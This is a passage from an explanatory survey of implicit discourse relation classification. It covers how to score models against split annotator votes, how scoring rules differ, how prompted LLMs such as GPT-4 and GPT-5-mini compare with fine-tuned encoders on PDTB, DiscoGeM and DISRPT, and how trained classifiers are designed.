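If six out of ten readers choose Cause, three choose Conjunction and one chooses Level-of-detail, the usual test keeps only Cause. Researchers can instead ask the model for a probability for each label and compare these with the readers' votes, often using Jensen-Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, this measure ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they have no label in common.

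The readers' distribution, P, is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose a model is certain of Cause, so that its distribution, Q, is (1, 0, 0). The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the two distributions. This gives M = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).
2. Measure how far each distribution is from M. For every label, multiply its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by M's, then add the results. For P, this is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05) = −0.249 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.151. For Q, it is 1 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322, because labels with a probability of zero add nothing.
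3. Average the two results. The divergence is (0.151 + 0.322) / 2 = 0.24.

The same calculation for two other possible answers shows how much this measure can differ from accuracy:

| Model's answer | Cause | Conjunction | Level-of-detail | Matches the majority? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of Cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Close to the readers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.02 |
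| Top two labels swapped | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | No | 0.07 |

The answer with the top two labels swapped is wrong on an accuracy test, but it is much closer to what readers think than the answer that gives Cause a probability of 1.

Some papers report the square root of the divergence, called Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers. On the 6-3-1 item, the answer that is certain of Cause has a distance of 0.49. Costa and Kosseim use this measure on the English part of DiscoGeM 2.0, a newer, four-language version of the corpus. With the 17 Level 2 senses, their fine-tuned model had an average distance of 0.478 from the readers' votes. GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, averaged 0.559, which is a larger distance than that of the certain answer on the 6-3-1 item.

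### Training on majorities, distributions and individuals

A model can also learn from split votes. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues compared several ways of training the same encoder, RoBERTa-base, on DiscoGeM:

- **Majority label:** the model learns only the most popular label for each item.
- **Frequent labels:** it learns every label that got at least 20% of the votes.
- **Label distribution:** it learns the share of votes for each label.
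- **Separate classifiers:** it learns each worker's labels with a separate classifier for that worker, on top of a shared encoder.
- **Annotator embeddings:** it learns a list of numbers for each worker that captures the worker's habits, and combines it with the text.

Every model was tested on three tasks: predicting the majority label, the distribution of votes, and the label that a particular worker chose. Level 1 had five classes (the four broad senses and "no relation"), and Level 2 had 17. In the table, higher accuracy and lower divergence are better.

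| Training | Majority label, accuracy (Level 1 / Level 2) | Vote distribution, divergence (Level 1 / Level 2) | Worker's own label, accuracy (Level 1 / Level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 58% / 44% | see below / 0.371 | 44% / 28% |
| Frequent labels | 57% / 29% | 0.153 / 0.342 | 44% / 20% |
| Label distribution | 60% / 47% | 0.118 / 0.269 | 46% / 29% |
| Separate classifiers | 39% / 3% | not reported | 34% / 10% |
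| Annotator embeddings | 70% / 40% | 0.123 / 0.450 | 84% / 44% |

For the majority-label model at Level 1, the paper gives a divergence of 0.748 and a Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences between the shares) of 0.570. These cannot both be right, because the divergence cannot exceed half the Manhattan distance. The finding that this model predicts vote distributions badly is more reliable at Level 2, where the two figures are consistent.

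With 17 classes, training on the distribution gave the best results on the first two tasks. It even led to better predictions of the majority label than training on the majority label itself (macro-F1 of 0.28 versus 0.24). This may be because the model can learn from the votes which items are clear and which senses people tend to confuse.

With five classes, annotator embeddings did best at predicting both the majority label and individual workers' labels. Accuracy for individual workers was 84%, but it fell to 50% when the researchers used the model's most common prediction for each item as the prediction for every worker. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from information about who was answering. For example, one worker strongly preferred Comparison and another preferred Contingency, and the model learned both preferences.

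That advantage shrank at Level 2, where the same model predicted only 44% of workers' labels. It did about equally well on workers who had labelled an average of 93 training items and on those who had labelled 540, so a shortage of examples does not seem to be the reason. It did much worse, at 25%, on workers who often disagreed with the majority. Some workers chose "no relation" when an item was hard, which is difficult to predict because it depends on what each worker finds hard. RoBERTa-base dates from 2019, and the researchers caution that stronger models might give different results.

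### Two rules for items with two labels

Even the small share of PDTB items with two labels can change a score noticeably, depending on the scoring rule. *Linguistic Cues for LLM-based Implicit Discourse Relation Classification* (Fan, Strube and Liu, 2026) describes two rules in current use. If the annotators recorded both Cause and Conjunction and the model answers only Cause, the model gets one correct answer under the first rule and two under the second, one for each label.

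The second rule can raise macro-F1 considerably when a sense is rare. Suppose five items are labelled only Synchronous, and the model finds two of them and never uses the label wrongly. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57. If three more items are labelled both Cause and Synchronous, and the model answers Cause on all three, its F1 on Synchronous stays at 0.57 under the first rule. Under the second, it gets credit for five of the eight Synchronous items, and its F1 rises to 0.77.

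Fan and colleagues scored the same models under both rules. The figures below are Level 2 scores for versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, that they fine-tuned with added information about how words in the two arguments are related.

| Model and corpus | Accuracy, first rule | Accuracy, second rule | Macro-F1, first rule | Macro-F1, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PDTB 2.0 | 64.49% | 65.61% | 48.37% | 53.17% |
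| Llama 3 70B, PDTB 2.0 | 69.01% | 69.96% | 51.30% | 55.28% |
| Llama 3 8B, PDTB 3.0 | 67.74% | 68.86% | 60.00% | 62.29% |
| Llama 3 70B, PDTB 3.0 | 70.74% | 71.74% | 61.08% | 64.34% |

Changing the scoring rule raises accuracy by about one point and macro-F1 by two to five. For the 70B model on PDTB 3.0, the change adds 3.26 points of macro-F1, while the added word information, which was the point of the study, adds 2.68 under the first rule. A reader who compared two papers without checking their scoring rules could mistake a change in scoring for a better method. Kim, Feng and colleagues (2020) had already complained in *Implicit Discourse Relation Classification* that inconsistent data preparation and evaluation made published PDTB scores hard to compare.

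The choice matters even more on DiscoGeM, where most items have several popular labels. Yung and colleagues scored GPT-4 both against the label with the most votes and against every label with at least two votes. If Cause gets six votes, Conjunction three and a third label one, only Cause is correct under the first method, but Conjunction is also accepted under the second. When two labels tied for the most votes, the researchers picked one at random as the correct answer, so a model could lose a point for choosing the other.

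### People and models on the same questions

If people disagree this much, a fair assessment of models should include people's scores on the same test. *DiscoTrack* reports such scores for English. Two people answered 30 randomly chosen items for each of its 11 tasks, and the researchers scored the models on the same items. People did better than every model, including GPT-5, on every task, but did not get a perfect score on any. They did worst at supplying missing connectives, a task the researchers consider partly subjective.

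Thirty items are too few to measure the size of the gap between a person and a model on any one task. If a person gets 18 of 30 right, or 60%, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so their accuracy over many such items could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 77%. If a model gets 12 of the same 30 right, there might be ten items that only the person got right and four that only the model got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 18% of the time.

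Shi and Demberg (2017), in *On the Need of Cross Validation for Discourse Relation Classification*, argue that even a standard PDTB test section with 761 implicit relations is too small to show whether one method is really better than another. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error on 761 items is about 3.5 points.

In DiscoTrack, people scored higher than the models on all 11 tasks. That would rarely happen by chance, so the overall human advantage is more certain than the gap on any single task. But the same two people answered every task, which is too few to show how much readers vary. Two people with less practice at this kind of annotation might have scored lower on the tasks that depend on a corpus's own rules.

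### Whether agreement is a ceiling

Agreement between people is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy, because a model can score higher than the rate at which two people agree on the same items. Raw agreement is a closer comparison for accuracy than kappa, which is corrected for chance, and some models already exceed the raw agreement figures above. The 70B model that Fan and colleagues fine-tuned reached 70.74% accuracy on the 14 senses of PDTB 3.0, while Hoek and colleagues' experts agreed on 66% of implicit relations and the Czech annotators on 57.7%. These results are not directly comparable, because the texts and labels differ.

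Suppose 60% of readers label an item Cause, 30% Conjunction and 10% something else, and the official label comes from one of these readers. A second reader will match that label with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and a model that always answers Cause will match it with probability 0.60. The model scores 14 percentage points higher because it always gives the most popular answer, while each person gives their own reading. The readers who choose Conjunction have not understood the text any less well than those who choose Cause.

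On items like this, the ceiling is the share of readers who choose the most popular label, unless something else helps to predict the official answer. Something else often does; a fine-tuned model, for instance, also learns the habits of the corpus's annotators. In one DiscoGeM item, the narrator says that Fanny was the first girl he ever dated, then that they went to see a film. One worker labelled this Conjunction and another Level-of-detail, and both are reasonable. If a corpus's annotators consistently choose Level-of-detail in such cases, a model can learn that preference and score above what independent readers would achieve. The annotator embeddings similarly gained their 34 points at Level 1 by learning people's habits.

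Scores usually fall when the conventions change. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on PDTB 3.0 without the added word information, and its Level 2 accuracy on the PDTB was 69.99%. On DiscoGeM, the same model got 52.57% on parliamentary speeches, 49.55% on novels and 55.37% on Wikipedia. The change of genre probably explains part of the drop. Some of what the model had learned still carried over, since it did about as well on the speeches as an earlier model trained on DiscoGeM itself (53.25%) and better on the other two genres.

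A rise in accuracy from 66% to 71% could therefore mean that a model reads better, or that it has learned which of two good answers a particular group of annotators prefers. But if nine out of ten readers choose Cause and the model answers Contrast, annotation conventions are unlikely to explain the error. Overall accuracy gives that error the same weight as choosing Conjunction on an item where readers split 6-3-1 among three relations.

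## Prompting a model to name the relation

Researchers can prompt a model without training it, even when its developer keeps the weights secret. But the score depends partly on how well the model understands the question, because it may have little more than the names of the labels to work from.

### What the prompt looks like

The usual prompt is a multiple-choice question. Here is a shortened and reworded version of the one that Yung and colleagues gave GPT-4, with Mary's story as the text:

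> Which option best describes the relation between these two arguments?
>
> Argument 1: Mary lost her keys.
>
> Argument 2: She could not enter her office.
>
> 1. Contingency.Cause (therefore)
> 2. Contingency.Purpose (in order to)
> 3. Comparison.Contrast (in contrast)
> 4. Expansion.Conjunction (also)

The full prompt had 14 options, each giving the name of a sense and one or two typical connectives. The connectives are meant to help because "therefore" appears far more often in a language model's training text than "Contingency.Cause".

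Prompts differ in how much other information they include. Li and Carenini's prompt for BeDiscovER lists the 17 DISRPT classes without defining them. *DiscoTrack* supplies definitions and the whole document. Researchers can also add worked examples, often one for each label, but scores vary a lot with the choice of examples. Yung and colleagues left examples out of their multiple-choice prompt for that reason, and because 14 of them would have made it very long.

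### What ChatGPT could do in 2023

In *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on explicit and implicit relations from PDTB 2.0. They compared three prompts. The first was a plain multiple-choice question. The second, an engineered prompt, asked for the broad (Level 1) and narrow (Level 2) senses together and, for implicit relations, paired each sense with a typical connective. The third added a hand-picked example of every sense to the second.

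| Accuracy | Explicit, Level 1 | Explicit, Level 2 | Implicit, Level 1 | Implicit, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.7% | 9.2% | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 39.4% | 43.3% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT, engineered prompt | 70.2% | 50.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 86.0% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Best trained system | 96.7% | not reported | 75.7% | 64.6% |

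With examples in the prompt, ChatGPT correctly named the broad sense of 86% of the explicit relations but only 44% of the implicit ones. On the 11 narrower senses of implicit relations, it was correct about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly two thirds for the best trained system.

The connective was in the text under all three prompts, yet accuracy on the broad senses of explicit relations rose from 39% to 86%. ChatGPT can hardly have become better at reading "because" between prompts, so most of the gain probably came from knowing which label the researchers wanted. Under the plain prompt, it even did better on the narrow senses than on the broad ones, although the hierarchy gives the broad sense for each narrow one. Chan and colleagues apparently asked for the two separately in this version, and the narrow label "Cause" is a more ordinary word than the broad label "Contingency".

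On implicit relations, the same help added only 11 points at Level 1, as one would expect if the examples mainly taught ChatGPT which labels go with which connectives. After seeing one "because" labelled Contingency, it can label the next, but implicit relations have no connective to match, so an example about lost keys helps little with a sentence about interest rates. ChatGPT did especially badly on Concession and on events that happen at the same time. When it could not identify the relation, it sometimes replied that there was no clear relation and sometimes defaulted to Cause.

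DiscoGeM was harder still. Chan and colleagues used 18 of its most specific labels, some with names like "arg1-as-subst", and ChatGPT got 10.8% right. When they spelled out the names in plain English and added a typical connective to each, accuracy rose to 20.8%. Macro-F1 rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, so the improvement was mostly on common labels.

Adding examples to the prompt lowered accuracy sharply, to 3.7% with one random example, 3.3% with three, and 2.0% with 18 typical ones. An earlier model that other researchers had trained on DiscoGeM scored 48.7%. Chan and colleagues suggest that good examples are hard to choose because an implicit relation can have more than one meaning. This may be part of the explanation, but 2% is so low that the longer prompt may simply have kept the model from following the instructions.

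### Four ways of asking GPT-4

Yung and colleagues suspected that 14 abstract options were too many to weigh at once. In December 2023 they gave GPT-4 the 1,463 implicit relations in their PDTB 3.0 test set, first with the multiple-choice prompt and then with three methods that break the question into smaller ones:

- **Connective insertion:** GPT-4 follows the two-step procedure that DiscoGeM's crowdworkers used, writing a linking phrase and then picking a clearer one, so it never sees the name of a sense.
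- **Yes-or-no questions:** it answers 14 separate questions, one for each sense. Each question comes with a short description from the annotation manual, an example that has the sense and one that does not.
- **Verification questions:** it answers 14 questions about the content of the relation. To test for Cause, the prompt asks which argument gives the reason for the other, and the possible answers are Arg1, Arg2 and none. For Mary, the right answer is Arg1, which counts as a vote for Cause.

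The yes-or-no and verification questions can each leave several senses standing, so a final multiple-choice question asks GPT-4 to pick one of them.

| Method | Prompts per item | Accuracy, 4 classes | Accuracy, 14 classes | Macro-F1, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 | 50.0% | 36.8% | 26.1% |
| Connective insertion | 2 | 30.5% | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 15 | 47.2% | 30.7% | 19.7% |
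| Verification questions | 15 | 52.8% | 37.0% | 25.8% |

None of the three methods was clearly better than asking the model directly. On 14 classes, verification questions got two more of the 1,463 items right than multiple choice did, but needed about 16 times as much input. Yung and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so a second run could easily reverse the order. The most accurate trained system they list scored 67.8% on 14 classes and 78.6% on four.

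When GPT-4 was given multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on the four broad classes was less than three points above the 47.4% that a program gets by always answering "Conjunction". Its macro-F1 on those classes was 45.8%, compared with 15.8% for the program, so it was not just guessing the most common label. But if someone used it to label a corpus this way, about half of the broad senses would be wrong.

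GPT-4's failure at connective insertion is surprising, because untrained people can do the task. It scored 15.5%, well below the 27.8% that comes from always answering "Cause". Yung and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, unlike people, cannot infer relations through connectives alone and needs a prompt that ties the connectives to the labels.

The procedure may also be partly to blame. GPT-4's first phrase determines which options it sees next. In one published example, the list has only three: "in short", "for the reason that" and "also". If the first phrase leads to a list without the right sense, the model can no longer choose that sense. The procedure may also work less well for relations inside a single sentence, such as Purpose, than for DiscoGeM's pairs of whole sentences.

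The other two methods erred in opposite directions. GPT-4 was too strict when asked yes-or-no questions. It accepted 3.6 senses per item on average, and these included the right one only 54% of the time. It rejected all 14 senses for about a tenth of the items. Yung and colleagues also asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, but it gave nearly every answer the same score.

When asked verification questions, GPT-4 accepted too many senses. The senses it accepted included the right one for 89% of the items, but it accepted 7.7 senses per item on average, more than half of those available. A random selection of that size would include the right sense about 55% of the time. When GPT-4 then had to choose one sense, it picked a correct one for only about two fifths of the items where it had accepted a correct sense.

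Some of these extra acceptances may be reasonable. The question for Synchronous was whether the two situations overlap in time completely, partly or not at all. Mary's keys are still missing when she fails to get into her office, so "partly" is a fair answer, even though the second sentence is clearly not there to report a simultaneous event. A verification question can show that a relation is compatible with the text, but annotators have to choose the relation that matters.

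GPT-4's results also varied enormously between senses. The figures below are for the multiple-choice prompt.

| Sense | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Instantiation | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cause | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Conjunction | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Asynchronous | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Contrast | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Level-of-detail | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
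| Concession | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Purpose is probably easy to identify because the grammar marks it. In one test item, a chain is reviewing its product list, and the second argument is "to avoid such problems". The "to" indicates purpose much as a connective would, although the PDTB counts the relation as implicit.

GPT-4's errors on Concession and Contrast look like a single problem. It found almost none of the Concession relations, and about six out of seven of its Contrast answers were wrong. The experts in Hoek and colleagues' study also struggled to distinguish the two, even when the text contained "but", and Yung and colleagues point out that several of GPT-4's confusions resemble those of people. The result for Level-of-detail is harder to excuse, because it is one of the three most common senses and GPT-4 missed nine out of ten cases.

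### Newer models on the DISRPT classes

The BeDiscovER results come from newer models, several of which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Carenini tested GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5), DeepSeek-R1, several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and some models that don't reason this way. GPT-5-mini did best in five of the six frameworks. The table compares it with DeDisCo, Ju and colleagues' trained system, which won the DISRPT competition. The last column shows the difference between DeDisCo and GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model work longer on each item.

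| Framework | GPT-5-mini, low effort | GPT-5-mini, high effort | DeDisCo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standard | 47.3% | 56.8% | 72.0% | 15.2 |
| RST | 42.3% | 46.6% | 64.9% | 18.3 |
| Discourse dependencies | 46.1% | 51.2% | 77.2% | 26.0 |
| PDTB | 42.9% | 47.4% | 79.0% | 31.6 |
| Extended RST | 33.9% | 36.0% | 71.8% | 35.8 |
| SDRT | 34.2% | 37.9% | 83.0% | 45.1 |

Li and Carenini put the average gap between reasoning models and trained systems at about 20 points, but even GPT-5-mini at high effort trails the best trained system, DeDisCo, by an average of 28.7 points over the six frameworks. The gap is below 20 points only for RST and the ISO standard. The prompted models answered a sample of the test items, while DeDisCo's scores probably cover the full sets, but sampling is unlikely to explain differences this large.

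The corpora under each heading vary too much for the table to rank the theories by difficulty. The ISO row covers a single Polish corpus, and under extended RST, GPT-5-mini scored 50.8% on GUM but 25.1% on GENTLE, another English corpus. Li and Carenini suggest that models do badly on extended RST because it is new and their training data contains little about it, but models do about as badly on SDRT, which has been around for decades.

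The Minecraft corpus, in which one player tells another what to build, accounts for much of the SDRT figure. GPT-5-mini got 27.1% of those relations right and DeDisCo got 90.0%. In one example, the first player asks for a square of red bricks, the second places the bricks, and the annotators label the link Result. The label makes sense to someone who knows the convention, but a newcomer might well see an instruction and a reply. Exchanges like this recur throughout the game, so a trained system can learn the convention and reuse it.

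The gap varies between languages too. In this selection, the fourth column gives the best of five trained systems for each language.

| Language | Training examples | GPT-5-mini, high effort | Best trained system | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22,000 | 45.8% | 78.6% | 32.8 |
| Thai | 8,274 | 64.9% | 97.1% | 32.2 |
| English | 133,731 | 47.1% | 78.4% | 31.3 |
| Italian | 944 | 40.8% | 72.0% | 31.2 |
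| Nigerian Pidgin | 7,834 | 36.9% | 60.4% | 23.5 |
| Polish | 7,040 | 56.7% | 72.0% | 15.3 |
| Czech | 978 | 43.2% | 56.1% | 12.9 |
| Basque | 2,533 | 42.5% | 54.4% | 11.9 |

Of the 16 languages, Chinese has the largest gap between trained systems and prompted models, and Basque has the smallest. The gap varies mainly because the trained systems' scores vary. GPT-5-mini scores only a few points higher in English than in Basque, while the best trained system scores 24 points higher. Li and Carenini found no significant correlation between the prompted models' scores and the amount of labelled data in a language.

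GPT-5-mini was surely trained on far more English than Basque. If poor comprehension of the text were the main obstacle, its English score should be well above the others, and it is not. This suggests that something common to all the languages limits its scores, and unfamiliar labels are an obvious candidate. The evidence is only suggestive, because the English score is an average over 14 corpora, including the Minecraft one, and the Basque score comes from one.

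### What more reasoning changed

Higher effort raised GPT-5-mini's score in every framework and in all 16 languages. The gain by framework ranged from 2.1 points for extended RST to 9.5 for the ISO corpus and averaged 4.9. On the PDTB-style version of GUM, GPT-5-mini went from about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer to about 740, but accuracy rose only from 44.6% to 47.4%. On the extended RST version, it used seven times as many tokens and accuracy fell slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%.

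Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter version, reasoning raised accuracy on the PDTB-style GUM from 33.2% to 44.2%. But it lowered accuracy on the Czech corpus from 34.5% to 28.4%, and on one of the Chinese corpora from 43.4% to 37.1%. Reasoning models also didn't always beat the others. On discourse dependencies, Qwen2.5-72B, which has no special training in reasoning, scored 44.9%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 44.3%.

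Li and Carenini found that longer reasoning steadily improved results on calculations with dates and times, but on many of their other tasks it just made the models wordier. A calculation has steps that a model can write down and check. A model needs a criterion to decide whether a sentence elaborates on the previous one or adds a new point. If the prompt does not supply one, longer reasoning may only produce more arguments for either answer.

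### GPT-5 on three related tasks

*DiscoTrack* includes the full GPT-5, and its three relation tasks make different demands. The scores below cover all the languages in each task.

| Task | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, with examples | GPT-4o mini, no examples | GPT-4o mini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 17 classes | 48.0% | 38.4% | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| Mark the connectives | 39.6% | 42.9% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
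| Supply a missing connective | 11.7% | 23.3% | 14.0% | 19.5% |

On the classification task, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, but its score fell by nearly 10 points when the prompt included examples. Chan and colleagues found that examples also lowered the score of ChatGPT, a much weaker model, on DiscoGeM, and by far more. A few examples cannot show how dozens of corpora use 17 classes, and they may have led GPT-5 to generalise from the wrong features.

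GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-5 at marking connectives, which is hard to explain if the task measures understanding. GPT-5 can surely interpret "because", but whether a particular "and" or "then" counts as a connective depends on the annotation rules. A model can understand a sentence and still get the item wrong by marking one word too many.

The scores for supplying a missing connective are also hard to interpret. In Mary's story, either "so" or "therefore" would show that the model understood the relation, but a test that accepts only the annotator's choice would mark the other wrong. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 11.7%, while mT0-XL, an older and far smaller model, scored 19.9%. This difference cannot reflect how well the two models read. Adding examples doubled GPT-5's score, which suggests that it had been giving the wrong kind of answer.

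GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini came out in 2025, and none of these scores carries over to later models.

### Missing the link or missing the label

Li and Carenini report that GPT-5-mini has trouble separating Cause from Explanation. In "Mary must have lost her keys. She is waiting outside her office," the wait is the speaker's evidence for the loss, not its cause, so the DISRPT class is Explanation.

A model that answers Cause for this pair has recognized that one sentence gives a reason for the other, but has mistaken the kind of reason. It scores zero, the same as a model that answers Contrast and misses the link altogether. GPT-5-mini's score of 47% could therefore mean that it fails to understand half of the text it reads, or that it understands most of the text but doesn't distinguish between relations as the annotators do. The central dispute about prompted scores is which explanation is right,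 and the answer could well differ between models.

There is some good evidence that models can recognize relations that they can't label. Chan and colleagues also gave ChatGPT three tests of causal reasoning. In one, COPA, the model reads about an event and picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. ChatGPT scored 95% with a plain prompt, better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa at 91%. With a similar prompt, it could name only 16% of the narrow implicit senses in the PDTB, even though Cause is one of the most common.

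COPA is an easier test, however, because it has only two options and the model is told that there is a causal link. HeadlineCause, a test built from pairs of news headlines, is closer to relation recognition because the model must also decide whether there is any link. ChatGPT scored between 71% and 73% without examples, about level with RoBERTa, but examples halved its score to 36% because it stopped recognising unrelated pairs. Yung and colleagues also cite Gao and others (2023), who found that ChatGPT can report causes where there are none and captures causality only when the text makes it explicit. High scores on causal questions may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer that a causal link exists.

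Most of GPT-4's errors on the PDTB seem to be more than confusion between neighbouring labels. With multiple choice, it got 63% of the items wrong on 14 classes and 50% wrong on the four broad classes. So only about a fifth of its errors were in the right broad class, such as answering Contrast when the correct label was Concession.

The others are not all failures of reading, because some reasonable disagreements also cross the broad classes. The speech about jobs in European cities can be read as Conjunction, which belongs to Expansion, or as Result, which belongs to Contingency. The PDTB's single labels cannot distinguish a defensible answer from a bad one.

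DiscoGeM's multiple votes can, at least roughly. The table gives the accuracies that Yung and colleagues report for seven classes.

| Answer | Matches the most popular label | Matches any label with two or more votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, multiple choice | 32.7% | 52.2% |
| Always "Cause" | 32.1% | 52.7% |
| Always "Conjunction" | 30.5% | 55.3% |

Accepting every popular reading as correct raised GPT-4's score by 20 points, but it raised the scores of the two programs that do not read the text by even more. Unusual but reasonable readings therefore cannot account for most of GPT-4's errors. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it favors using only the two most common labels. On macro-F1, GPT-4 scored 28% and the two programs about 7% each.

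The result from verification questions looks more encouraging, partly because GPT-4 could give several labels for each DiscoGeM item. Its lists overlapped with the readers' labels at an average F1 of 50.6%, which Yung and colleagues compare with 58% between crowdworkers and experts on part of the corpus. But GPT-4 listed 3.9 of the seven labels on average, and long lists score well on this measure. Given how many labels the items have, a program that always listed all seven would score about 43%, which puts GPT-4 about midway between that program and the human figure.

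GPT-4 seems to have missed many links as well as misplacing labels. The same check can't be done for GPT-5-mini on BeDiscovER, because the DISRPT data gives each item a single class. GPT-5-mini overused Elaboration, the most common class, and confused it with Conjunction. Ju and colleagues found the same confusion in DeDisCo, which was trained on the corpora. If a system still confuses two classes after training on many thousands of labelled examples, the data probably doesn't separate them clearly.

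Li and Carenini note that annotators agreed well on most of these corpora, often with a kappa above 0.7, and take the models' low scores as a sign that the models have much room to improve. They probably do, but the comparison is uneven. Annotators read a manual, usually practised on shared texts, and worked with the labels of their own framework, while GPT-5-mini got only a list of 17 names. Few people would reproduce the annotators' decisions from that list, however well they understood the text.

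### The argument from task demands

Psychologists face a similar problem with young children. A child may fail a test because they lack the ability being tested or because they did not follow the instructions. Everything a test requires beyond that ability is called a task demand. To choose the right DISRPT class, a model has to understand the two arguments, but also know what 17 labels mean, distinguish them and answer in the right form. A failure at any of these steps lowers the score in the same way.

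According to Li and Carenini, Hu and Frank (2024) showed that more complex tasks can particularly disadvantage smaller models, making them look less capable than they are. BeDiscovER's test of the word "otherwise" fits this pattern. Definitions and examples doubled GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 72% but lowered a small Qwen3 model's accuracy from 24% to 16%.

Researchers can reduce the demands on a model by measuring sentence probabilities instead of asking it a question. Hu and Levy (2023) used these probabilities, which measure how likely a piece of text is according to the model. A researcher could compare the probability of "Mary lost her keys, so she could not enter her office" with that of the same sentence using "but" instead of "so". A model that assigns a much higher probability to the version with "so" is sensitive to the relation, whether or not it has learned the term Contingency. Li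 and Carenini considered such methods but thought them less suited to a benchmark that also requires models to build structures.

The argument is serious, though it has limits. Chan and colleagues' results on explicit relations are a clear example. ChatGPT's score rose from 39% to 86% even though the connectives were visible throughout, so treating the first score as a measure of understanding would have been badly wrong.

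Hu and Frank's finding concerns small models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are among the largest of their time, and they can follow instructions far more complicated than choosing from a list of 14 or 17 options. If task demands explained the low scores, removing a demand should also raise them, and in Yung and colleagues' experiments it mostly did not. Connective insertion removed the labels, and accuracy fell by more than half. Yes-or-no questions removed the need to compare 14 options, and accuracy fell by six points. Each method brought demands of its own, so these results do not refute the argument, but explaining every failure by the demands of the test would make the argument untestable.

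A model can also do well on an easier test without understanding the relation. With two options instead of 17, it has a 50% chance of guessing right, and simple word associations might be enough to make it prefer "so" to "but". If a model scores high on a simple test and low on a demanding one, it may understand the relation but not know the labels, or it may equally have picked up a shallow cue.

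A better experiment would keep the items and options the same and vary only the information given about the labels, for instance by giving GPT-5-mini the manual for each corpus. If GPT-5-mini then distinguished Cause from Explanation, its earlier errors would have come from the unclear boundary between those two labels. If it still answered Contrast where nearly every reader sees a cause, a poor description of the labels would not explain that error.

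## Training a model on labelled relations

A prompted model has to infer how annotators used the labels, which a trained model learns from thousands of examples. In the usual PDTB 3.0 split, researchers train a model on about 17,000 implicit relations and test it on about 1,500 others. On the 14-class task, the best trained systems get about 70% of these right, compared with 37% for GPT-4 when researchers prompted it in 2023.

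### From two arguments to a label

The simplest design joins an encoder to a classifier. For Mary's story, RoBERTa's input is a start marker, "Mary lost her keys", a separator, and "She could not enter her office". Because the encoder processes both arguments together, its list of numbers for the start marker, called a vector, can carry information about how they relate. The classifier scores each label from that vector and turns the scores into probabilities:

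p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

If the scores are 2 for Cause, 1 for Conjunction and 0 for Concession, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If that label is Cause, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples.

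Most of the learning has to happen in the encoder. Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim (2025), in *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, compared training only the classifier with training the encoder as well. With XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, accuracy on the DISRPT development data (labelled items set aside for tuning) was 32% when they trained only the classifier and 66% when they trained both.

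Turk and colleagues' own system, HiDAC, encodes the two arguments separately and compares the resulting vectors. It also adds a contrastive loss, which gives each of the 17 labels a vector and trains the encoder to place each pair of arguments near the vector for its correct label. HiDAC reached 67.5%, against 66.8% for the best ordinary encoder, but they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.0, which they prompted on samples of the same data, scored 40.9%, a gap much larger than the differences between the trained designs.

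### Predicting the missing connective

A second design reuses the task RoBERTa originally learned from, filling in blanks in ordinary text. The input gives both arguments, followed by a sentence stating which conjunction joins them, with the conjunction left blank for the model to fill in. A fixed table then maps the word to a sense, for example "but" to Comparison and "so" to Contingency. Heng Wang and Changxing Wu use this design in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, citing its superior performance, but their own results show little difference. On the four broad senses of PDTB 2.0, systems that fill in a connective score between 70.8% and 71.8%, and the best of the others scores 72.5%.

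A fixed table works badly for ambiguous connectives such as "while". Liu and Strube (2023), in *Annotation-Inspired Implicit Discourse Relation Classification with Auxiliary Discourse Connective Generation*, get around this by having the model generate a connective and then choose the sense from the connective and both arguments together. This follows the order in which PDTB annotators work. Each training example has four parts: Arg1, Arg2, the connective *c* that the annotator inserted, and the sense *y*. In its simplest form, the loss for predicting both is the sum of two terms:

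L = −ln p(c | Arg1, Arg2) − ln p(y | Arg1, Arg2, c)

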